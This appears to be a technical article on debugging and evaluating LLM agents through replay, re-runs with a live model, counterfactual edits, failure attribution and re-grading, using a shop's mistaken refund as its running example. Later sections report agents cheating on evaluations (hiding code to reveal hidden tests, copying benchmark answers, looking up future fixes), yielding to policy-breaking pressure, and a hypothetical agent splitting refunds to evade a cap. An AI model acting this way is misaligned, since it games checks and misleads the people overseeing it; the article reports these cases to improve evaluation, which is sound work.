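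Developers can also write the stand-in answers by hand. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes replacing the model with an object that has the same interface and returns chosen responses. This lets a developer test a case that nobody has recorded, such as a 600-dollar refund. But the developer has to imagine the failure first, and few would think of a model that puts an order number in the amount field. It seems sensible to use recordings for failures that have happened and handwritten answers for similar cases.

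Recordings are also useful as bug reports. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* suggests that a user record a faulty session and send the file to the support team, who can replay it on their own machines. Docker's tool removes authorization headers before saving, so that developers can keep the files alongside their code. But the body of a request may still contain a customer's name and address, which the shop wouldn't want in a code repository.

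### Where a replay can still diverge

Replay is deterministic only if the recorder captures everything that can vary. Suppose the shop's harness checks that an order is less than 30 days old, and nobody marked the clock as a boundary. The check passes during the original run in September and fails during a replay in December. The replay stops because the harness never calls `issue_refund`. If the harness used the clock only to put a date in the customer's message, the replay would finish and pass the count check.

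Like Temporal, Nakajima forbids unrecorded clock readings and random numbers. It also forbids the code between boundaries from contacting outside systems directly. Nothing enforces these rules while the agent runs, but a strict replay compares each new event with the recorded one, so it detects a violation and identifies the first event that differs. The default replay is permissive and does not detect violations. Another tool, reeltime, has a command that checks an agent before recording for anything that would make its runs irreproducible.

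Chronicle's replay can miss a change in the order of events if the counts stay the same. If the shop runs a fraud check before each refund and a programmer accidentally moves it to after the refund, both functions still run once, so the replay accepts the new order. Chawla and Koul say that a hash over the sequence of crossings would detect such changes with little overhead, but the version they tested doesn't have one.

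Parallel calls cause a related problem. If an agent looks up two orders at once, the lookups may start in a different sequence during the replay, and order 48213 could receive the other order's total. Matching on arguments would prevent this mix-up, since the order numbers differ. Chronicle doesn't support parallel tool calls.

Chronicle also stores a streamed response as one finished text, although the response originally arrived in pieces. A replay therefore can't reproduce a fault caused by the harness acting on half a message. Chronicle also doesn't yet repeat errors that tools raised during the original run. If the payment system had timed out and the harness had responded by paying twice, a replay would omit the timeout that led to the second payment. The October 2026 version of Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric does repeat recorded errors from the model provider's software, and it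 blocks replay for some streaming interfaces that it can't handle correctly.

Hidden state, which is anything that affects later steps but isn't in the recorded outputs, is harder to deal with. It matters most when tools run live. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied it in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone, payment and music apps in which agents act by writing code. They reran the code from 71 failed runs in fresh copies of the apps, without calling a model. They counted a replay as a match if it produced the same printed outputs, database changes and test results as the original run.

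When Liu and Lu used the run's declared settings, 42 of the 71 replays matched. The number rose to 68 when they also reset the random-number generator before every step. Most of the mismatches under the declared settings were harmless. In 25 replays, the first difference was in the printed expiry times of login tokens, and 24 of these still ended with the right database changes and test results when allowed to continue. In four other replays, the printed outputs and test results matched but the phone app's database didn't.

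A replay can pass every check and still behave differently at the next step. Liu and Lu took one run whose replays matched under both settings, and added a step that used an old login token after logging out. One replay accepted the token and added an entry to a playlist, while the other rejected it. The replay that accepted it had created 20 different tokens during the run, so logging out cancelled only the latest one. The other had created the same token every time, so logging out cancelled it. The printed outputs showed only the first token, so they didn't reveal this difference. Liu and Lu selected this single case to explain the mechanism, and they found no mismatches in 12 runs from another benchmark.

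Coding agents have similar problems. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that 80 of 111 recorded runs replayed exactly when the researchers executed the agents' commands again. In the other runs, the first mismatch came at a median of step 26, usually because a command printed a random token, a generated name or a list in no fixed order. The researchers dropped those runs because continuing from a different state would have meant studying a different history.

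Hidden state could make the shop's cut-point test pass for the wrong reason. If the test payment system already lists order 48213 as refunded, `issue_refund` will refuse the payment whether or not the new cap works. The shop should restore the state from before the refund and check that the cap caused the refusal.

### Tools with side effects

A replay that reuses the model's responses but runs the tools live could send the 48,213 dollars again. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's September 2026 evaluation of NovaFabric found this gap. NovaFabric's default replay made no live model calls in any of ten scenarios, but only two finished within the 300-second limit. The others were waiting for network connections, because the system wasn't using recorded tool results and the tools were contacting real machines. The replay report wrongly listed tool calls as served from the recording, which made the problem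 harder to notice. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has since corrected the report.

The October version also serves recorded results for several kinds of tool. By default, it ends the replay if a call has no recorded answer or a recorded answer is left over. It runs a tool call live only if the recording can't answer it and the operator has allowed that class of effect. The classes are no effect, reading data, writing data, and effects on outside systems, with a separate class for tools whose effects are unknown. For example, an operator can allow a replay to read the order database but not to issue refunds. The system reports network connections during a replay but doesn't block them. Seyedkazemi Ardebili hasn't repeated the September evaluation on this version.

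The most important setting controls what happens when a request has no match in the recording. *Pollard* (2026) describes a strict mode, which fails without executing the operation, and a hybrid mode, which executes it and records the result. Hybrid mode is convenient for filling gaps in a recording, but would be dangerous for the shop. If new code reduced the refund from $48,213 to $500, the request would no longer match the recording, and hybrid mode would pay out the $500. An example in ZenML's *replay and overrides* uses the safer setting, where tools take their answers from the recorded session and the replay fails if an answer is missing.

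Blocking the network, as agrepl does, protects outside systems even if the matching goes wrong. It doesn't protect local files, so an agent that deletes files also needs a disposable copy of its working directory. Chawla and Koul recommend a sandbox, an isolated test environment, whenever a cut-point replay runs a destructive tool.

### What a perfect replay proves

If a full replay matches its recording at every step, the code around the model still behaves the same way when it receives the same answers. How strongly a match supports this depends on what is compared. Comparing call counts shows only that the harness made the same number of calls to each boundary, while comparing arguments also shows that it passed the same arguments. Nakajima demonstrates the stronger match with an investment-research agent whose run contains 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two executions produced identical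 logs of 671 events, with all answers read from prepared files. Nakajima claims determinism only for replaying an existing log, not for new runs of the agent.

An outsider can also use replay to check a record. The essay *reproducible agent trajectory* compares this to reproducible builds, in which anyone can compile published source code and check that the result matches the distributed program. Similarly, someone could replay a coding agent's recorded actions and check that they produce the code it delivered. This would not confirm the agent's reasoning, although the essay claims it would. If someone had replaced a model response in the record with another that led to the same code, the replay would still succeed, because it reuses the recorded responses without checking them.

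For the same reason, the shop can't use replay to find out whether better instructions would have prevented the refund. Suppose the shop rewrites the description of `issue_refund` to state that the amount must be in dollars, never the order number. A full replay that matches by count still produces 48,213, because it returns the recorded response. A replay that matches on the whole request stops at the first model call, because the tool description has changed. To find out whether the new wording helps, the shop has to send it to a live model several times.

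## Running a past decision again with a live model, and finding the step that caused a failure

The shop can start with c2, the recorded context after which the model requested a refund of 48,213 dollars. It can switch off the refund function and send c2 to the model repeatedly. Some responses will probably contain 48.20 and others 48213, even though the input is the same each time.

### Why the same context gives different responses

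A language model writes its response one token at a time. It computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. Atil, Aykent and colleagues give the formula in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), where y is the logit and T is the temperature:

```
probability of token i = exp(y_i / T) / (sum of exp(y_j / T) over all tokens j)
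```

Suppose the model has written "48" in the amount field and only two continuations are plausible, ".20" and "213". If the correct one's logit is 0.44 higher, the model picks the wrong one about 10% of the time at the shop's temperature of 0.2. It would pick the wrong one 39% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 1.2% of the time at 0.1.

A model often responds differently to the same context even at a temperature of zero, where the software takes the token with the highest logit and the response should always be the same. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that a temperature of zero made ChatGPT's code more repeatable but did not remove the variation. Researchers still disagreed about the reason at the time. Atil and colleagues confirmed that top-p, which limits the draw to the most likely tokens, has little effect on repeatability.

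Rounding causes some of the variation. Computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 if it adds from left to right, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds up to 101.

Servers also process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the processor adds the numbers for each request. The same context can therefore get slightly different logits when the server is busy than when it is quiet. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is ahead. The model then generates the rest of its output from a different text.

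A server can avoid the problem with batch-invariant inference, which adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published work on this method in 2025. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) cites that work and concludes that an operator can get repeatable output from an open model on its own machines, but that setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a closed model's output repeatable. In its own tests with GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, the average pass rate over five runs was 0.77, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, warn that exact repetition may be unavailable from hosted models, and they didn't get it from the one service they tried.

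The provider may also have updated the model without changing its name, in which case the shop's re-runs test the new version. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the shop can still send c2 to its successor, but it can no longer measure how often the old model made the mistake.

When a re-run goes beyond a single response and calls live tools, outside data adds more variation. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that received a normal answer from Wikipedia's servers in its original run. In the re-run, the servers refused the request because they had received too many.

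### How many re-runs it takes

Small differences add up over a long run. If each of 20 steps repeats with probability 0.95, and the steps are independent, the whole run repeats with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Chance that each step repeats | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
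| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

These figures are for repeating every step, but a run can take different steps and still fail in the same way. To measure how often that happens, Luan and colleagues ran 200 web tasks on three frameworks for systems of agents that exchange messages, and kept the 536 runs that failed. They then reran each failed task three times from the beginning, with the same model at temperature zero. On average, 67.97% of the new runs reproduced the original failure, and 41.42% of the failures recurred all three times.

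If every failure had the same 68% chance of recurring, only 31% would have recurred three times in a row. The observed figure is higher, which suggests that some failures recur reliably and others rarely do. A team therefore can't assume that a benchmark's average rate applies to the incident it is investigating.

Luan and colleagues also tried their own system, SymTrace, which reuses the recorded answers up to the step where the failure occurred and runs everything from that step live. This raised the reproduction rate to 80.78%, and 52.43% of the failures recurred all three times. The gain was 9.8 percentage points when the replay covered two or three steps and 25.7 points when it covered nine or more. Most of the replays were short, which limited the overall gain. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and a check of 72 of its judgments found five errors, all of them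 real reproductions that it had labelled as different failures. The true rates are therefore probably a little higher.

For the refund, the shop only needs to send c2 again, so each re-run is a single model call. If the model makes the mistake with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n calls is 1 − (1 − p)^n. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing a mistake that occurs one time in ten, the shop needs 29 calls. For a mistake that occurs one time in a hundred, it needs 299.

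If all 29 responses contain the right amount, a true error rate of up to about 10% is still compatible with that result, so the shop can't conclude that the problem is gone. Seeing the error once doesn't give a useful estimate of its rate either. Even with ten errors in 100 calls, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%.

### Testing a cause by changing one step

The log shows that the order number entered the context before the wrong refund amount. The order number may have caused the error, but an order number also entered the context before every correct refund last week. A log records the sequence of events, which isn't enough to show that an earlier event caused a failure.

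Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how a count from logs can mislead. They analyzed ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs for studying attacks. In 84.9% of the successful attacks they could classify, the harmful content had reached the agent through a service's response instead of a local file. Since 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way, the figure mostly reflects how the designers built the collection, not how dangerous service responses are. After adjusting for the type of attack and behavior, Pakhomov and Nijkamp couldn't tell whether the route made any difference.

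Even an obvious error isn't necessarily the cause of a failure. *VERSE* (2026), which describes a system for improving agent harnesses, reports experiments that inserted faults into runs and then continued them. Only 35.7% of the faults made the run fail. Duplicating a retry loop did so in 99.2% of cases, while shortening the context did so in just 0.4%. An investigator who stops at the first visible error in the log of a failed run could easily blame one that the agent would have recovered from.

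A better test is to change the suspected cause, keep everything before it the same, and run the rest again several times. If the failure rate differs from that of unedited re-runs, the change made a difference. For the refund, the shop would replace the order number in c2 with a code made of letters, such as KETTLE-A. It would have to do the same everywhere else the number appears in the context, including in the earlier tool call. If the shop only deleted the number, the model would have nothing to put in the order field and might ask the customer for it instead.

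Here are some invented results, with 100 responses to each version:

| Version of c2 | Responses with the order number as the amount |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 |
| Order number replaced by KETTLE-A | 0 |
| Order number replaced by 51987 | 9, all requesting 51,987 dollars |
| Customer's postcode replaced, order number kept | 11 |

The unchanged version shows how often the mistake occurs without any edit. The postcode version is a placebo, which tests whether any edit at all would remove the error. The version with 51987 is the most informative, because the wrong amount changes with the order number. These results would be strong evidence that the model copies the order number into the amount field.

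The shop needs enough responses for this to work. With only ten responses to the KETTLE-A version, it would have a 35% chance of seeing no errors even if the edit had no effect. With 100 responses to each version, a split of ten errors to none would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times.

The test doesn't show what the shop should fix. *Sports Agent* (2026), which describes a data-analysis agent, distinguishes between a missing capability, inadequate guidance and a failure to follow an available rule. The description of `issue_refund` may never have said that the amount is in dollars, or it may have said so and the model may not have followed it. The shop can add or rewrite the sentence about dollars in c2 and count the errors again. If this also removes the errors, both edits affect them, and it makes little sense to look for a single cause.

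### Finding where a longer run went wrong

When a failure involves several steps, the agent has to continue after the edit, because editing the text of a finished trace would not show whether the agent passes the error on or recovers from it. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), a study of agents that search for information in several rounds, replaces the evidence from one round and lets the agent resume from the next. The shop could, for example, change the paid total in the lookup result to 4,820 dollars and see whether the agent notices that the customer asked for 48.20.

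It also helps to compare the failure rate from the beginning of a run with the rate when resuming partway through, as *Before the Fall* does for 120 calendar, refund, email and inventory tasks. Suppose the refund goes wrong in 10% of runs from the beginning and in 10% of runs resumed after the order lookup, so the lookup made no difference. Once the model has requested 48,213 dollars in its second response, every continuation pays out the wrong amount, because the harness doesn't check it. The failure rate therefore jumps from 10% to 100% at that response, and the payment function only carried out the request.

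*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) argues that the step that carries out a harmful action, such as a mistaken refund, is usually not the step that decided on it. The method changes a step, runs the agent forward from there repeatedly and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. When several steps interact, it divides the credit using Shapley values, which average the effect of adding each step over all possible orders. In a synthetic test with two interacting steps and one irrelevant one, the method assigned them 0.44, 0.45 and about zero. The total was 0.909, close to the correct 0.91. These tests used simple models with a known answer, so they don't show how well the method works on real agents.

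The investigator must also be able to change the surrounding software, not just the agent's steps. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) considers payment systems in which messages arrive late, arrive twice or disappear. An investigator who can change only the agent's decisions will blame the step the agent took without the missing message. In the shop example, the investigator would blame the model when the harness had failed to deliver the total.

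Hidden state can distort these tests too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved states from an environment in which tools fail at random, using fixed actions instead of a model. They made five copies of each of 24 states and gave the copies the same random seed. Copies of the same state always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved state didn't include how far the original run had advanced through its sequence of random numbers. Saving that position too removed every difference.

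An engineer who only compared the copies would have concluded that the restoration worked. Checking the final grade wouldn't have helped either, since it was the same for every run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend continuing from the restored state without any edit and comparing the result with the original run. Researchers rarely restore a working state at all. Two language models classified 41 papers on agent failures. One found a single paper that restored a working state partway through a run and continued the same agent, and the other found three.

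### Finding the responsible step by reading the log

Running these tests at every step takes a lot of computation, so many researchers use a language model to identify the faulty step from the log. This field is called failure attribution, and its best-known benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 126 of them come from a system called CaptainAgent and 58 from Magentic-One, in which one agent plans and directs the others. People labelled the decisive error in each run, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

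Shah and Kathrotia recount that the best of three initial methods identified the step that caused the failure in only 14.2% of cases. In *RAFFLES*, last revised in January 2026, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2025) report 51.59% on the CaptainAgent runs and 27.59% on the Magentic-One runs. *AgenTracer* presents a small model trained specifically for this task, which did up to 18.18% better on Who&When than much larger general models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. All these figures predate the strongest current models, which may do better.

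Some of the apparent errors come from the labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the runs and considered the labels uncertain in 14. In some, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. In others, one agent gave a bad instruction and another carried it out badly. In seven runs, they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with 53% of the certain labels but only 7% of the uncertain ones. The wording of the task also affected accuracy. On the Magentic-One runs, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 6% to 24% after Ma and colleagues numbered the steps and added a short reminder of the labelling rules.

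The judges also work from incomplete logs. Who&When includes each agent's output at each step but not the context the agent received. A judge with the shop's full record would have more evidence, so it could be more accurate.

*Who&When Pro* avoids uncertain labels by creating the failures. Its designers replay the beginning of a successful run exactly, insert one error and let the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep a run only if the error turns success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs, each with a known error at a known point. Inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than those that agents make on their own.

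A high score on a benchmark can also be misleading. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined judges trained on the labels of a benchmark called ALFAgent. Even a small model scored at least 99.7%, 41 percentage points above GPT-4.1. It had learned that the agent's written reasoning stops near the labelled step. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after that point, the trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 points.

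For now, an automatic reading is best used to choose which steps to test. In 22.6% of 208 failed coding runs, VERSE's top choice matched a step that people had marked, compared with 9.7% for a random choice. That is too unreliable to assign blame, but it reduces the number of experiments needed.

### Repairs that succeed by luck

In DoVer, a model reads a failed run, proposes what went wrong at a particular step and writes a correction to the plan or to an instruction. DoVer then restores the run up to that step, applies the correction and lets the agents continue, three times for each correction. It confirms the explanation if at least two of the three runs succeed. It rejects the explanation if the agents follow the correction in at least two runs but make little progress. The result is inconclusive if, for example, the agents don't carry out the correction.

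Ma and colleagues tested this on Magentic-One with two groups of tasks from Who&When (web searches from AssistantBench and general questions from GAIA) and a separate group of easier GAIA questions:

| Tasks | Corrections tested | Runs that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Rejected | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
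| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easier | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

On a set of mathematics problems with a different agent framework, 49% of the corrected runs succeeded. In one rejected case, the model had attributed the failure to an agent not finding a data file. The agent had already opened that file, and telling it to open the file again changed nothing. In an inconclusive case, the correction told an agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, which it had no tool to do, so the case provides little evidence about whether the explanation was right.

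The published Who&When logs contain the agents' messages but not the saved state needed to resume a run, so Ma and colleagues had to run the tasks again and collect new failures for these experiments.

A repaired run may also succeed by luck, because every continuation generates new responses, and one of them might have avoided the mistake even without the correction. DoVer's rule of two successes out of three reduces this risk somewhat. DoVer also compared its results with two methods in which a model criticizes the final answer and tries to improve it. Neither repaired any of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When. Resuming each run from the same step without a correction would have measured the effect of luck more directly, but neither method did this.

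Investigators are more likely to blame an irrelevant step if they count a single success as proof. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) treats a step as causal if at least one replacement for it turns the failure into a success. If each rerun has a 10% chance of succeeding by luck and the investigator tries five replacements for a step, an irrelevant step has a 41% chance of passing this test. In a run with 20 irrelevant steps, about eight would look like causes.

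Luan and colleagues designed SymTrace's repair experiment to distinguish the effect of a repair from luck in rerunning the task. Their method, Suspicious-Node Intervention, uses fixed rules and a judge model to look for four kinds of symptoms, such as a broken constraint or repeated actions without progress. When it finds a suspicious step, SymTrace rebuilds the run up to that point, adds an instruction based on the symptom and continues live. They compared this method with resuming at a random step, resuming at the last step, and three ways of starting the task again. They tested every method on the same 536 failures.

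| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Resume at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Resume at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Start again with criticism from another agent | 3 | 3.73% |
| Start again after reflecting on the failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Start again without guidance | 3 | 6.90% |
| Resume at a suspicious step with a specific instruction | 1 | 20.15% |

Starting again gave the agents three attempts, yet it repaired only about a third as many failures as one targeted attempt, so chance doesn't explain the difference. The random-step result shows that resuming partway through a run doesn't explain it either. Both methods that used feedback on the failed answer did worse than starting again without guidance. Chance can also turn a success into a failure. When Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs, 85 of the 162 new runs failed.

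This is good evidence that the targeted repairs did more than produce another random attempt, but it doesn't show that each repair corrected the original cause. The method chose a better place to intervene and also gave a specific instruction, and the experiment didn't test these changes separately. Resuming at the same suspicious step with a neutral message would help separate their effects.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of a repair to improve the original diagnosis. The method selects a suspected step, continues the run with a correction for that step, and uses any change from failure to success as evidence for its final choice. On four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than other methods with the same judge model, and the gains were largest on runs with structured tool calls. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the study included placebo messages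 and corrections at the wrong step, but didn't measure how faithfully it had restored the original runs.

Repeating a run can't reveal that some successes are lucky. In one of Luan and colleagues' tasks, agents had to find out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. None of the runs found the weather data. With two of the methods, the agents admitted this and failed. When they started again without guidance, they gave the accepted answer, 30%, based on general weather patterns, and the evaluator counted this as a repair. An investigator should therefore read the repaired run as well as its score.

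*ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by whether the same agent succeeds after the proposed fix, but notes that a fix can work without addressing the earliest cause. For example, a 500-dollar cap would have blocked the shop's refund every time, but the lack of a cap doesn't explain why the model wrote 48213.

### Whether recorded reasoning can replace the test

Many models write out their reasoning before they respond, and the shop's log could include it. Suppose the recorded reasoning for the refund contained the sentence "the amount for this order is 48213". *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) points out that the written steps may not describe the computation that produced the response, so this sentence may not explain the refund. To find out whether a step mattered, someone has to change it and see whether the answer changes.

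If the shop can edit the reasoning, it can replace 48213 in that sentence with 48.20 and have the model continue from there 100 times. If the wrong amount appears as often as before, the sentence didn't cause it. If the error disappears, the sentence influenced the amount, but the shop still wouldn't know why the model wrote that sentence. The shop can't run this test with many hosted models, because the provider hides the reasoning or doesn't let customers change it.

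The model's explanation afterwards of why it chose the amount is even weaker evidence, because it is a new response to a new context and the model can't look up what happened during the earlier computation.

A model can also be less likely to correct a mistake that appears in its own reasoning. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models explicitly corrected false statements 23 to 93 percentage points more often when researchers moved the same statements from the model's reasoning to messages from a user, a tool or its memory. If the shop wants to test a sentence from the recorded reasoning, it should therefore change only the sentence's content and leave it where it was, because moving it into a user's message would change how the model treats it.

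## Grading past runs again without re-running them

The experiments on c2 concern a single refund. The shop also needs to know how many earlier refunds went wrong in the same way, and it can find out from the log without sending anything to a model. To re-grade the stored runs, software applies a rule written after they took place and compares the new verdicts with the old ones. The shop can also re-grade runs when it gets a better grader or learns of a new type of failure.

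Suppose the shop's old grader passed every run in which the payment system returned "ok" and the customer received a message. It therefore passed the 48,213-dollar refund. The new rule fails a run if the refund exceeds the paid total. Here are invented results for 20,000 runs from the past year:

| | New rule: pass | New rule: fail | New rule: cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader: pass | 18,640 | 31 | 1,200 |
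| Old grader: fail | 129 | 0 | 0 |

Someone should read the 31 runs that changed from pass to fail. In six, the refund equals the order number. In 22, a staff member had approved a refund that included return postage. In the other three, an older version of the harness logged amounts in cents, so 4820 meant $48.20. Wang and colleagues warn about this kind of error in their review, because records in the same format don't necessarily mean the same thing.

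The 1,200 undecided runs date from before the shop logged tool arguments. Counting them as passes would hide any wrong refunds among them. In the 129 runs that only the old grader marked as failures, the payment system declined the refund, so the shop should keep both verdicts.

The new rule can also miss the mistake it was written to catch. If order 312 cost 480 dollars and the agent refunded 312 dollars, the amount is wrong, but the rule doesn't flag it because it is below the total paid. The shop needs another rule that compares the refund with the order number.

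### Why outcomes alone mislead

The old grader looked only at how each run ended. Most benchmarks for agents do the same, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that the resulting scores can't be trusted unless someone also reads the logs. They collected cases in which reading the logs changed the interpretation of a score:

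- Web agents found the benchmark's own dataset online and copied the answers.
- Coding agents looked up the future fix for a bug in the project's version history.
- A grader for CORE-Bench accepted too narrow a range of numbers, which understated the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%.
- Customer-service agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, which a plain "fail" doesn't distinguish from a harmless mistake.

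Kirgis and colleagues also examined τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents help simulated airline customers. They found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. They then excluded these tasks and recalculated the scores of 13 agents. The average share of tasks that an agent got right in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

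The score nearly doubled mostly because the faulty half of the benchmark was removed. The two averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on those tasks. The higher score doesn't show how the agents would do on corrected versions. The search also could not find tasks that accept wrong answers, because it began with tasks that almost every agent failed, and the grading instructions considered only failed runs.

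In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. A model read the same logs for these tasks and marked the runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar benchmark scores. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise ratio, but the difference would matter to an airline choosing between the two models.

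### One set of runs, three time horizons

Re-grading can also change a headline result without any error in the logs. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) gave three estimates from the same runs:

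| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model METR tested hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

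Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why that interval is so wide. Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on METR detecting the cheating, because any cheating it missed still counts as success.

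METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors.

The shop could face the same choice after it introduces its 500-dollar cap. Suppose the shop owes a customer 900 dollars and the agent issues two refunds of 450. The customer gets the right amount, but the agent has evaded the cap. The shop should decide how to count such runs before it calculates a success rate, and if the choice changes the rate a lot, it should publish the rate under each rule.

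### How reliable model graders are

A rule can compare two amounts, but it is hard to write one that checks whether the agent treated a customer fairly or explained the policy correctly, so many teams use a language model as the grader. They often check the grader by measuring how often it agrees with people, which can be misleading. If 1% of the shop's refunds are wrong, a grader that passes everything agrees with a careful person 99% of the time.

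Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the formula:

```
kappa = (p_o - p_e) / (1 - p_e)
```

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side passes a run. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the grader that passes everything scores 0.

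*ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents, provides a real example. People judged 278 decisions that GPT-6.1 Sol had already graded:

| | People: pass | People: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model: pass | 186 | 12 |
| Model: fail | 16 | 64 |

The model and the people agreed on 250 of the 278, or 89.9%. The model passed 71.2% and the people passed 72.7%, so they would agree 59.6% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.899 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596), or 0.75. On safety criteria, people confirmed 81 of the model's 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails.

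Norman and colleagues tested 21 models as graders on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments of which of two responses was better. On the JudgeBench benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with the correct label 66.7% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.31. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.88.

Some caution is needed with their most striking result, that about 85% agreement on the benchmark MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only 0.48. With their assumed chance agreement of one third, 85% would give a kappa of 0.78. They left ties out of the agreement figure, which probably explains much of the gap.

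A grader can also repeat its verdicts almost perfectly and still be biased. Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability score of 0.992 out of 1, but when it saw each pair of responses in both orders, it chose the response in one position about 69% of the time. An unbiased grader would choose that position 50% of the time. Good results on one benchmark also didn't carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, so they might do better in normal use.

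Grading an agent's run is quite different from choosing between two chat responses. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) examines 2,160 customer-service runs from a benchmark with airline and retail tasks, a case much closer to the shop's. The benchmark's grader compares the final database with the expected one. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, graded the same runs from their transcripts. It gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded a run again, but it agreed with the benchmark's grader on only 56.2% of runs. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed.

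To find out which grader was right, two people labelled 120 of the runs. In 11 of these, the agent made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation the customer wasn't entitled to cancel. The small model passed one such cancellation, in which the conversation was polite and ended smoothly. The table shows how each grader treated these 11 runs and the 55 runs that the people judged fully correct.

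| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy document | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy document | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Comparison with the expected database | 0 | 9 |

The policy document made no useful difference to the small model and led the strong one to mark most of the correct runs as failures. The simple rule checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. Its perfect score on the forbidden changes follows from Im's definition, which includes only changes that the task didn't call for. Its few false alarms are better evidence that the rule is useful.

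That rule would pass the shop's 48,213-dollar refund, because the customer was owed a refund and the agent issued one. It missed 29 of the 53 runs in which people thought the agent had decided wrongly about a change. In 25 of those 29, a change was due, but the agent made it with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The shop also needs the rule about amounts.

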